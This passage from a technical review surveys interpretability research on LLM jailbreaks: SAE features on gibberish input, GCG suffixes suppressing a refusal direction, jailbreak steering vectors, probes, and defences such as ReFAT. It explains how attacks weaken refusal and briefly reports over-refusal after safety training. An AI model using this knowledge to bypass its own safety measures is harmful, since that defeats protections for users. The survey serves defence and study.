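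Meaningless input can activate meaningful features. In another experiment, the same researchers trained SAEs on the activations of a CLIP image model while it processed 1.3 million images of random noise. They then looked for the photographs that activated each feature most strongly. For many features, these photographs showed a single kind of thing. For some of those features, adding the feature's direction to the activations of unrelated images changed the model's label to that kind of thing.

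These SAEs were trained on noise, without any natural images, so their features could have turned out to be unrelated to photographs. The result is therefore better evidence that meaningless input activates ordinary features than one from an SAE trained on ordinary data, which can describe gibberish only in terms of familiar features. A comparison with random directions would strengthen this evidence, since the photographs that score highest along any direction may resemble one another. The features also depended on the training run. Two sets of noise-trained SAEs shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers and only 14% in layers 5 and 6.

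Unfamiliar input doesn't make activations more spread out by every measure. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder questions make a language model's last hidden state more concentrated. Their main measure is the share of the vector's squared length that its largest coordinates account for:

$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

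Here $T_k$ contains the largest $k$ per cent of the coordinates. The share rose as maths problems got harder, as multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, and when a supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned. Jin and colleagues suggest that models develop dense representations for patterns they have mastered and use sparser ones for the rest.

This is compatible with the results on shuffled text, because Jin and colleagues measured coordinates instead of dictionary features and saw a clear effect only in the final layers. If many active features write to the same few coordinates, those coordinates can dominate the vector. A hard question also differs from a garbled one. Still, L0 at a middle layer is a poor guide to how concentrated the activations will be at the end of the network.

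How much an attack raises L0 depends on the layer. In the image classifier that Gorton and Lewis studied, PGD raised L0 much more than the single-step attack did at the last layer, but at the first layer the single-step attack raised it by 28% and PGD by 12%. This is possibly because L0 mostly reflects how noisy the input looks at early layers, and the attack's effect on the classifier's decision at later ones. L0 on the tokens of a suffix might also be a misleading measure of the attack's effect at early layers.

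### The energy score

In *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), much the same group combined reconstruction error and unusual features into a single number, which they call the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $Dz$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data. $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature fires on the training data. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. At a strength of 2, a feature that normally fires on one token in a thousand adds 13.8 to the score, and one that fires on one in ten adds 4.4. A feature that fires on more than half of all tokens lowers the score.

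The second term depends on both the number of active features and their strength, though Suresh and colleagues describe it as capturing the number. A rare feature firing at three times its usual strength adds as much as three equally rare features firing at their usual strength. The formula as written seems to give reconstruction error very little weight. The first term is about 1 for a typical training token, while the average score on ordinary text in their main experiment was 527.9, so the second term presumably accounts for nearly all of that score.

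For that experiment, the researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. The stories contain practically no typos, so misspelled words were new to the model. Because it read text one character at a time, a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. They then misspelled a chosen share of the words, for instance by swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. When every word had a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more distinct features at layer 6 than on clean text.

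The energy score at the same layer rose too, but it also rose on well-written text in other styles.

| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Stories without typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with half the words misspelled | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare scored higher than stories in which every second word was wrong. The score measures distance from this model's training data, so a high score alone doesn't mean the text is gibberish or an attack.

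The researchers measured how well the score separates misspelled passages from clean ones using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen misspelled passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance. They compared the score with the entropy of the model's predictions and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average after allowing for the normal spread in each direction.

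| Measure | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no SAE. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, the mean score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 with 80% of words misspelled, and the two sets of scores overlapped more. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama had probably seen many typos in training. They did not score optimised suffixes, although it would be easy to do so and to compare each with a shuffled copy.

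### GCG suffixes and their near copies

Random strings differ from GCG suffixes in obvious ways, such as containing fewer real words. *Between the Bars*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, compared GCG suffixes with closer baselines that were very similar to them in meaning. According to one reader's notes on the paper, the researchers built each baseline by replacing every token of a suffix with its nearest neighbour, the token most similar to it. The baseline is then about as disjointed as the suffix and touches on the same subjects, but it is not the product of a search.

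The paper reports that the GCG suffixes were highly out-of-distribution (unlike what the model was trained on), even compared with these near copies. According to the reader's notes, the measure was the probability of the model's most likely next token, which was much lower for GCG suffixes. A low top probability is a known sign of unfamiliar input in classifiers, but it is a less specific sign in language models because it also occurs in ordinary text wherever many continuations make sense, as after "Her name was". The result indicates that the optimised suffixes were harder to continue than their near copies, but it does not identify which features were responsible.

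The researchers also clustered the activations without labels, using k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the activations, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With two centres, the groups mostly matched the division between jailbreaks and near copies, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been one of the largest in the data.

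Clustering doesn't show what distinguishes the two groups. If the GCG suffixes made the model comply and the near copies didn't, the clusters may simply separate states that precede compliance from states that precede refusal. The reader's notes also suggest that the GCG suffixes often contained glitch tokens, which are thought to be tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. If the near copies contained fewer of them, rare tokens alone could have produced the two clusters.

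In the last experiment, a steering test, the researchers built a concept vector by contrasting the activations at the suffix's final token for jailbreaks with those for near copies. Adding this vector to the activations on plain harmful requests made the model produce harmful text, and subtracting it made the model behave better. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

The paper concludes that these attacks are "bugs" that induce "features". The suffix is the bug, because it is text unlike anything the model learned to handle. Nakkiran used "bug" more narrowly, to mean an accidental flaw in a classifier. The feature is the suffix's effect on the model, which researchers can understand and perhaps control. The second version of the abstract calls this effect a structured change. According to the first version, the suffixes are similar in meaning to the outputs they induce, so the choice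 of tokens may not be entirely arbitrary.

This is a compromise between the explanations based on reuse and on accidental flaws, and the steering test supports part of it. The vector worked on requests with no suffix, so the harmful behaviour does not require strange text. But the test doesn't show that the model uses the same direction on ordinary text. Like any concept vector, this one may mix several differences between the two sets of prompts. Korznikov and colleagues also found that even random steering can raise compliance somewhat.

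### Fluent jailbreak prompts

Suresh and colleagues also studied 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks in ordinary language. A typical prompt asks the model to play a private investigator who ignores the rules, or presents the request as part of a research project. Because these prompts are fluent, the results do not apply to gibberish prompts produced by optimisation.

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4,571 of the prompts and refused 5,367, according to a language model that judged the replies. Suresh and colleagues recorded SAE features at layer 19 on the final token of each prompt and found that the number of active features (L0) was higher for successful jailbreaks. Of the 100 features most strongly correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in a successful jailbreak and 5.3 in an unsuccessful one. They conclude that successful jailbreaks are further out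 of distribution and that the additional features distract the model from refusing.

The gap between 10.2 and 5.3 is hard to interpret unless the counts come from prompts that weren't used to select the features. The difference in overall L0 doesn't have this problem. In a separate test, a classifier that used only the number of additional features distinguished successful from failed jailbreaks with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing failure. This count carries some information about success, though not a lot.

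The study includes no harmless prompts, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Without them as a baseline, the difference in L0 doesn't show that either group is unusual. Suresh and colleagues say that comparing harmless and adversarial prompts was not their aim, and they give no energy scores or reconstruction errors for the jailbreaks.

The additional features may simply reflect the reply that the model is about to begin at the end of the prompt. A refusal is usually short and formulaic, while the successful reply in one of the published examples is a detective's monologue. Starting that monologue probably requires more features than starting "I can't assist with that request." Harmless creative requests of the same length would test this. If they activated as many features as successful jailbreaks, the higher L0 would reflect the kind of reply and not a departure from ordinary text.

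The researchers then fine-tuned the model so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, compliance fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.09%, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before. The defence was effective, but this doesn't show that the surplus features caused the jailbreaks. The training pushed the model towards its average state before a refusal, so it may have worked by strengthening whatever normally produces a refusal.

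The same method gave a similarly ambiguous result on speech transcripts full of recognition errors. Moving the model's features towards their average on clean text improved its answers to questions about the transcripts by 8.9 percentage points. But it also improved answers about the clean text, which had no errors to correct, by 7.9 points, so much of the benefit may have come from training on the task.

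### How often the same features fire elsewhere

Some SAE features that fire on a large share of tokens have a clear meaning. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and describes some that track a token's position in the text, some that stay on through long blocks of text, and some that respond to numbers. When the researchers removed the directions these features span and trained a new SAE on what was left, no new high-frequency features appeared. They infer that the features reflect something in the model and aren't an artefact of SAE training. Adding any suffix will change a feature that tracks position, because the prompt becomes longer.

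Features can also reflect how researchers construct their prompts. For *LLMSymGuard*, also called ConceptGuard, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) rewrote harmful questions as disguised, indirect requests and kept those that Llama-3.2-1B answered. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's activations. Only 473 features had an average activation above the threshold of 0.005, and the researchers called the rest dead. Of the active features, they classed 339 as junk, which fired mainly on punctuation, common function words or stock phrases, and 134 as rich, which fired on words related to the prompt's subject.

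One junk feature fired most strongly on the word "here". In all its top examples, the word came from "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", an opening the researchers used in every prompt. This feature would look like a near-perfect sign of a jailbreak when compared with ordinary requests, although it only detects a fixed phrase. The same problem can arise when researchers test one optimised suffix on many requests, since features for the suffix's own tokens will then fire in every attack.

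The dead category may include features that matter. A feature that activates at a strength of 5 on one token in a thousand has an average activation of 0.005, so it would count as dead even if it were important on that token. An optimised suffix could contain such a token. The SAE was also trained on only 1,500 prompts at most, which may explain why so few features were active.

Even the rich features were not specific to harmful prompts. Aswal and Hudelot tested several rules for blocking jailbreaks on 250 new harmful prompts and 250 general-purpose queries written by GPT-4.1. One rule blocked a prompt if any rich feature fired unusually strongly on any token. It caught 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of the harmless ones. The high false-positive rate is less surprising given how many chances the features have to fire. If each of the 134 features passed its threshold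 on one token in a thousand, a 50-token prompt would contain about seven such events.

A rule that required at least eight rich features to fire strongly on the same token did much better than single features, blocking 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of harmless ones. However, the SAE took its input from the attention output of the model's first block, where activations mostly reflect the words of the prompt. The combinations therefore probably indicate harmful subject matter, which a plain harmful request would share, rather than the disguise's effect on whether the model answers.

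## Studies of a single refusal or harmfulness direction

The refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests. Projecting a token's activation onto it gives a single number, which is easier to track across thousands of attacks than the thousands of numbers an SAE produces, most of which are unrelated to refusal. Several groups have measured this projection for GCG suffixes and found that successful suffixes lower it. It is less clear whether other kinds of jailbreak do the same.

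### One suffix on one model

Arditi and colleagues used GCG to generate 100 suffixes of twenty tokens, each tuned on one harmful request. They analysed only one suffix, which worked on a wide range of requests, and tested it on only one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They wanted to study more suffixes and models, but had trouble finding suffixes that worked across both requests and models.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 128 harmful requests that the model refused, running each one alone, with the GCG suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, it measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at every layer. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with random suffixes. With the GCG suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests, and attention shifted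 from the request to the suffix.

The random suffixes rule out extra length and gibberish as the cause of the fall. But Arditi and colleagues did not include GCG suffixes that failed to jailbreak the model, so the fall could still be a general effect of optimising a suffix.

Cosine similarity can also fall without any change along the refusal direction. Suppose an activation extends 6 units along that direction and 8 units perpendicular to it, so its length is 10 and its similarity is 0.6. If a suffix increases the perpendicular part to 18 units, the similarity drops to 0.32, although the refusal component is still 6. This could still weaken refusal, since models normalise activations before each layer processes them, but the mechanism would be different from suppressing the refusal feature.

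It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it a refusal direction because of its effect on behaviour, but say it might represent harm or danger. They found that harmful prompts also activate it strongly in four base models, which don't refuse harmful requests. A low value under attack could therefore mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but this no longer leads to refusal. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. This seems to conflict with their own result, unless the two studies measured different things.

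### Restoring the direction during an attack

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, extended the analysis to three models and four attacks. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 7B. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and a set of hand-written templates. They started from 400 harmful requests and kept those that each attack had turned into a successful jailbreak. They then computed the average shift that attack $A$ caused at each layer:

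$$r_A = \mathbb{E}_x[h(A(x))] - \mathbb{E}_x[h(x)]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation on the original request and $h(A(x))$ is the activation on the attacked version. For all four attacks, this shift pointed away from the refusal direction much more than expected by chance, except in the earliest layers. The chance baseline was the difference between two random groups of prompts. A random suffix or a failed attack would have been a better comparison, because almost any added text might move a harmful request somewhat closer to harmless ones.

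Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They ran the successful attacks again but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average value on the original harmful requests:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}_{\text{harmful}}$$

Resetting the refusal direction to its usual value, while leaving all other components as the attack had set them, stopped nearly all the attacks without making the model's replies worse. The reset should have made little difference if the suffixes had left the refusal direction unchanged and activated other features that outweighed it. The result therefore favours the explanation that the suffixes suppress refusal.

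However, the reset used one average for all requests, and requests that are easy to jailbreak may start below that average. If so, the reset gave them a stronger refusal signal than they had before the attack. Resetting each request to its own original value would avoid this.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the most damaging change an attacker could make to the activations. They compared it with 99 random directions for each request, and the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top for making a compliant answer more likely than a refusal. This shows that the refusal direction is far more damaging than a typical direction, but 99 random samples from a space of thousands of dimensions are unlikely to include the most damaging direction.

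### Training a model to refuse without the direction

If attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a model that can refuse without it should resist them. Yu and colleagues tested this with a method they call ReFAT. They fine-tuned each model to refuse about 5,000 harmful requests, and for some of those requests they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations. The direction changes as the model learns, so they recomputed it every four training steps. They also trained on harmless conversations to keep the models useful.

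They compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the model's token embeddings. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered under the GCG attack and after the researchers removed the refusal direction.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, direction removed | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, direction removed | Gemma 7B, GCG | Gemma 7B, direction removed |
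|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 85.6% | 61.4% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 44.2% |
| Continuous adversarial | 11.8% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 67.2% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training did little to protect the models against GCG, so ReFAT's benefit came from removing the direction during training rather than from the extra examples of refusal. However, continuous adversarial training protected the models almost as well, even though removing the refusal direction still jailbroke them fairly often. A model can therefore resist GCG while its refusals still depend heavily on one direction. Perhaps continuous adversarial training made the direction harder for any input to suppress. ReFAT's results fit the theory that GCG works through the refusal direction, but they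 don't show that a defence has to target that direction.

Some GCG suffixes still broke Llama 3 after ReFAT. Yu and colleagues noticed that these often made the model answer in another language or in casual English. They give one example in Italian and one in slang, but don't report how many of the remaining successes were of this kind. They suggest that the refusal direction misses such cases because they calculated it from ordinary English instructions. These suffixes may have relied on ordinary features, such as those for language and tone, that have little to do with refusal.

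### Several refusal directions, one point of failure

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reported that, across six attacks including GCG, jailbreaks reduced activation along the refusal direction by up to 83%, averaged over layers. Coalson and Hong also found that removing a single direction greatly increased the number of harmful answers in four models, even though other researchers had already found that refusal involves several directions.

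Coalson and Hong then trained models to have real backup directions for refusal. They found a direction whose removal disabled refusal, removed it, and trained the model to refuse without it. They repeated this several times, each time removing all the directions found so far. The six attacks succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average against the resulting models, and Coalson and Hong report that the attacks could not fully suppress all the new directions at once. This is consistent with the attacks normally succeeding by suppressing refusal directions.

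It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the backups. On Llama 2 7B, refusal training without any removal had already reduced GCG's success rate from 58.0% to 3.5%. But it also made the model too cautious, reducing the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered from 72% to 30%. A fair comparison between defences therefore has to consider both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests answered.

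Other work suggests that safety representations are spread across many layers and token positions instead of sitting at a single site.

### Suffix push

Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been tuned on, giving 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and in a check it agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

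They related success to three quantities. Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a_i$ the activation on request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activation on the same request with suffix $j$, all measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal connectivity of a request is how strongly it activates the refusal direction without a suffix, and the suffix push is how much the suffix lowers this value:

$$c_i = a_i^{\top} v, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = a_i^{\top} v - a_{ij}^{\top} v$$

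A request that starts at 8 and falls to 3 has a push of 5. Because these values are dot products, the push, unlike cosine similarity, doesn't change when the activation grows only in other directions. The third quantity, the orthogonal shift, is the size of the change perpendicular to $v$.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used logistic regression to measure how strongly each quantity was related to the odds of success. Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. The analysis also accounted for unmeasured differences that make some requests and suffixes succeed more often than others.

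| Quantity | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Suffix push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |

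*Not statistically significant.

One standard deviation of extra suffix push multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 1B (a coefficient of 1.28) and by about 35 on Llama 2 7B (3.56). An attack with a 10% chance of success would rise to about 29% on the first model and 80% on the second. Suffix push was the strongest predictor in every model when each predictor was tested alone, and in every model except Vicuna when they were combined.

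Refusal connectivity behaves oddly in the table. On its own it predicted success only in Vicuna, but it mattered in three models once the regression included push. The definitions suggest why. After the suffix, the activation along the refusal direction is

$$a_{ij}^{\top} v = c_i - \Delta_{ij}$$

For the same push, a request that starts higher also ends higher, so the model is more likely to refuse it if success depends on this final value. This would produce a negative coefficient for connectivity and a positive one for push, as in the joint analysis. The starting value alone could still be a poor predictor if effective suffixes bring most requests down to a similar level. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that GCG suffixes influence the state before the reply more than the request does.

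The orthogonal shift was a fairly good predictor on its own in three models, but it was much weaker in the joint analysis, and its effect became negative in two models. Suffixes that push hard against refusal apparently also cause many other changes, most of which don't help the attack. Some of these changes may be interpretable. For instance, *From Stories to Features* (2026), which tracks many concept vectors at once, reports that answering requests written in code was among the three concepts that GCG suffixes shifted most in Qwen3-8B.

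Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also compared successful GCG suffixes with failed ones, which Arditi and colleagues did not do, and found that suppression of the refusal direction isn't a general effect of these suffixes. In each model, the three most successful suffixes sharply reduced the similarity to the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely reduced it.

These relationships are strong, but they are correlations. The researchers measured the activations just before the reply, so a low refusal value might partly reflect that the model was already about to comply. The restoration experiment by Yu and colleagues is better evidence that the low value helps cause compliance. The three quantities and their interactions also accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen2.5 but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

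The similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was tuned on and the new request explained at most 4.8% of the variation. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, push and refusal connectivity had much the same effects as for Qwen2.5's own suffixes. Too few attacks with Qwen2.5's suffixes succeeded on Llama 3.2 for any effect to be significant.

### A vector that works against other jailbreaks

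All the suffixes in that study came from one method. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether different methods share a mechanism. They applied 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, odd formatting and GCG suffixes, to 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector by averaging the difference between the model's activations on requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it.

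The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in four models. To test whether this similarity mattered, the researchers reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a vector from the model's activations, both as it read the prompt and as it replied. They used vectors from the same type of jailbreak and from other types, all scaled to the same length. The table shows the average share of jailbreaks that still succeeded.

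| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The GCG vector stopped every jailbreak tested on both Vicuna models and on Qwen1.5-14B, including those written in ordinary language. In a published example, a vector from another type of jailbreak stopped a GCG attack. Too few types of jailbreak succeeded on Llama models for an equally broad comparison, and the tests on those models did not include a GCG vector.

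Random vectors also stopped between about 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks, so some attacks are easily disrupted, although in some cases the model no longer answered the question. Steering also lowered MMLU accuracy by up to 16 percentage points for Qwen1.5-14B, where its result had been near-perfect, but by no more than 2.8 points for the Vicuna models and MPT-7B.

### Perceived harmfulness and success

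The middle column of the table shows a test of what the jailbreak vectors have in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery built a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful requests and harmless versions with nearly the same wording, to limit unrelated differences. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless questions. They then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering. The jailbreak vectors became much less effective on three of the four models, so lowering perceived harmfulness seems to be an important part of what those jailbreaks share. Removing the component made almost no difference on MPT-7B, and the edited vectors still worked better than random ones on all four models.

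Successful jailbreaks also lowered activation along the harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction in most models. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most were not the most successful. Hiding the request among unrelated tasks and mixing it with requests for poems caused the largest drops, yet the poem jailbreak worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B. On Qwen1.5-14B, a villainous role-play prompt had a fairly small effect on this activation but succeeded about 96% of the time.

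This doesn't contradict the strong results for suffix push. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured the drop in harmfulness only in successful attacks and compared each attack type's average drop with its success rate. If every attack that lowered harmfulness below some threshold succeeded, the size of the drop among successful attacks would be a poor guide to how many attacks crossed the threshold. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues included failures and compared individual pairs within one type of attack, which is a better way to detect a relationship.

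The harmfulness vector may also miss how some jailbreaks work. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers, most clearly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. Such a jailbreak could succeed with only a small drop in perceived harmfulness. This hypothesis could also explain why the 2023 study found little change in harmfulness under adversarial suffixes, while Arditi and colleagues found a large change in their refusal direction.

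### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the idea of a shared mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and also tested the plain requests, for 10,800 attempts. For each of five models, they trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns.

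Kirch and colleagues' linear probes were right 77% to 89% of the time when the test attacks came from the same methods as the training attacks. The researchers then tested probes on a method left out of training, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe, but was between 74% and 79% on Ministral-8B, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, though they acknowledge that universal features might exist that their probes couldn't detect.

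The study provides little evidence about gradient attacks. GCG is one of the 35 methods, but the charts of success by method include it only for Gemma 7B. It ranks ninth there, so it may have been among the ten methods left out for that model, but the results for those ten don't name them. The study also used the same prompts for every model instead of tuning suffixes on each one. The results therefore mainly cover jailbreaks in ordinary language and simple encodings, whereas Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested a GCG vector directly on three models.

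### A shared remedy without a shared predictor

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested whether a change that stops one kind of jailbreak also stops others, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether the signs that one kind will succeed also predict success for others. Both results can hold if different kinds of jailbreak weaken the same refusal signal through different features.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses when its refusal feature is above 5, and a plain harmful request activates that feature at 8. A linear probe trained on role-play attacks learns the score $12 - 5r + 3p$, where $r$ is the activation of the refusal feature and $p$ is the activation of a role-play feature. A positive score predicts that the attack will succeed.

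| Attack | Refusal feature | Role-play feature | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, fails | 7 | 2 | −17 |
| Role-play, succeeds | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Suffix, fails | 7 | 0 | −23 |
| Suffix, succeeds | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The probe is right about both role-play attacks but predicts that every suffix will fail, because suffixes don't activate the role-play feature. If 60% of the suffixes succeed, its accuracy on them is 40%, which is worse than guessing. The jailbreak vector from the successful role-play attack still works against the successful suffix. That attack lowered refusal by 6, so subtracting its vector from the suffix raises refusal from 3 to 9, and the model refuses.

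The probe still scores the successful suffix above the failed one, so it ranks the attacks correctly but puts the boundary between success and failure in the wrong place. A similarly misplaced boundary may explain why some of Kirch and colleagues' probes did worse than chance on new methods. The training data was balanced between successes and failures, but success rates differ widely between methods, so a boundary that suits one method may not suit another. The AUC doesn't depend on the boundary, so it would show whether the probes still ranked attacks correctly. If it were also near chance, the methods would probably differ in more than their side effects.

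When one vector stops several kinds of jailbreak, that is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem. Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a harmless request, so a vector that strengthens refusal could stop attacks that had never weakened it. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to push activations away from the pattern for successful jailbreaks, then gave the models 100 plain harmful requests. Steering with the best neural-network probe reduced compliance from 21.0% to 4.8%, even though these requests contained no jailbreak.

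The evidence that GCG suppresses the refusal direction doesn't depend on this kind of steering. Yu and colleagues only restored activation along the direction to its usual level for harmful requests, and Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that the drop in activation distinguished successful suffixes from failed ones. Jailbreaks in general plausibly share an effect on refusal, but the features that produce it probably vary by method.

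## Which harm and refusal features change under attack

Researchers measure harm features and refusal features separately because a drop in activation along the refusal direction does not show whether the model still represents the request as harmful. They then alter the features and check whether the reply changes.

### Separating harm features from refusal features

Yeo and colleagues did this with SAEs on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they took the ten dictionary features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then estimated how much each one contributed to a refusal. Testing the features one at a time would have taken too many runs, so they used a gradient approximation:

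$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's strength on a harmful request, and $z_i'$ is its strength after the researchers removed the refusal direction. The quantity $m$ is the probability that the reply starts with the word the model would choose without the refusal direction, minus the probability that it starts with "I", as in "I cannot help". A large effect means that changing this feature alone would shift the model strongly from refusing towards answering. The researchers kept the 20 features with the largest effects.

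Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm. They called the features found in all seven categories refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), because a feature that matters for refusal in every category probably has to do with refusing itself. They called the others harm features, because these probably respond to the subject matter of the categories where they were found.

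Experiments that reversed each group of features, by multiplying its activations by a negative number, supported this division. Reversing the refusal features made the models answer many more harmful requests than reversing the harm features did, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request. Reversing the harm features also lowered the refusal features' activations on the template tokens, by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing a random set of features 100 times as large lowered them by only 5% and 19%. These results fit a sequence in which harm features activate refusal features, which then make the model decline.

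The labels only loosely match the division between harm and refusal features. Among the Llama refusal features whose labels Yeo and colleagues publish, one concerns safety and suitability, which fits a cautious reply. Another concerns violence and the consequences of conflict, which sounds like a harm feature, and a third concerns advertising.

The harm features are also a narrow selection. The search for them began near the refusal direction, so their average cosine similarity to it was 0.19, not much below the refusal features' 0.23. The search would have missed a feature that represents danger without contributing to refusal. The SAEs may also fail to capture some of the refusal signal. In Gemma, the base-model SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after further training on conversations.

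### Disguised requests

Yeo and colleagues studied disguised requests from WildJailbreak and readable suffixes that frame the request as, for example, fiction or satire. Their attack results don't cover the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces, because they found GCG ineffective on both models.

They measured how much less each group of features activated on the disguised requests than on plainly worded versions that the model refused.

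| Fall in activation | Gemma, attack succeeds | Gemma, attack fails | Llama, attack succeeds | Llama, attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

In both models, refusal features fell about four times as far in successful attacks as in failed ones. Harm features differed less between successes and failures, and in Llama they barely changed.

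The fall in harm features seems too small to explain the fall in refusal features. Reversing Llama's harm features lowered its refusal features by 51%. If switching the harm features off completely would do the same, and smaller changes have proportional effects, a 10% fall in harm features would lower refusal features by about 5%, but they fell by 40%. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 0.49 × 48%, or about 24%, but the actual fall was 73%. The estimate is rough, because refusal features might switch off abruptly once harm features drop below some threshold. It also covers only the harm features that the search found.

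The two versions of a request also use different words, and SAE features often respond to particular words. Yeo and colleagues suggest that Gemma's harm features activated less because the disguised requests avoid openly harmful verbs. But they also found that the large drops came mainly from the template tokens, which are identical in both versions. Some of Gemma's harm features may therefore behave partly like refusal features, which would make the 49% a poor measure of how well the disguise hid the harm.

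### Readable suffixes

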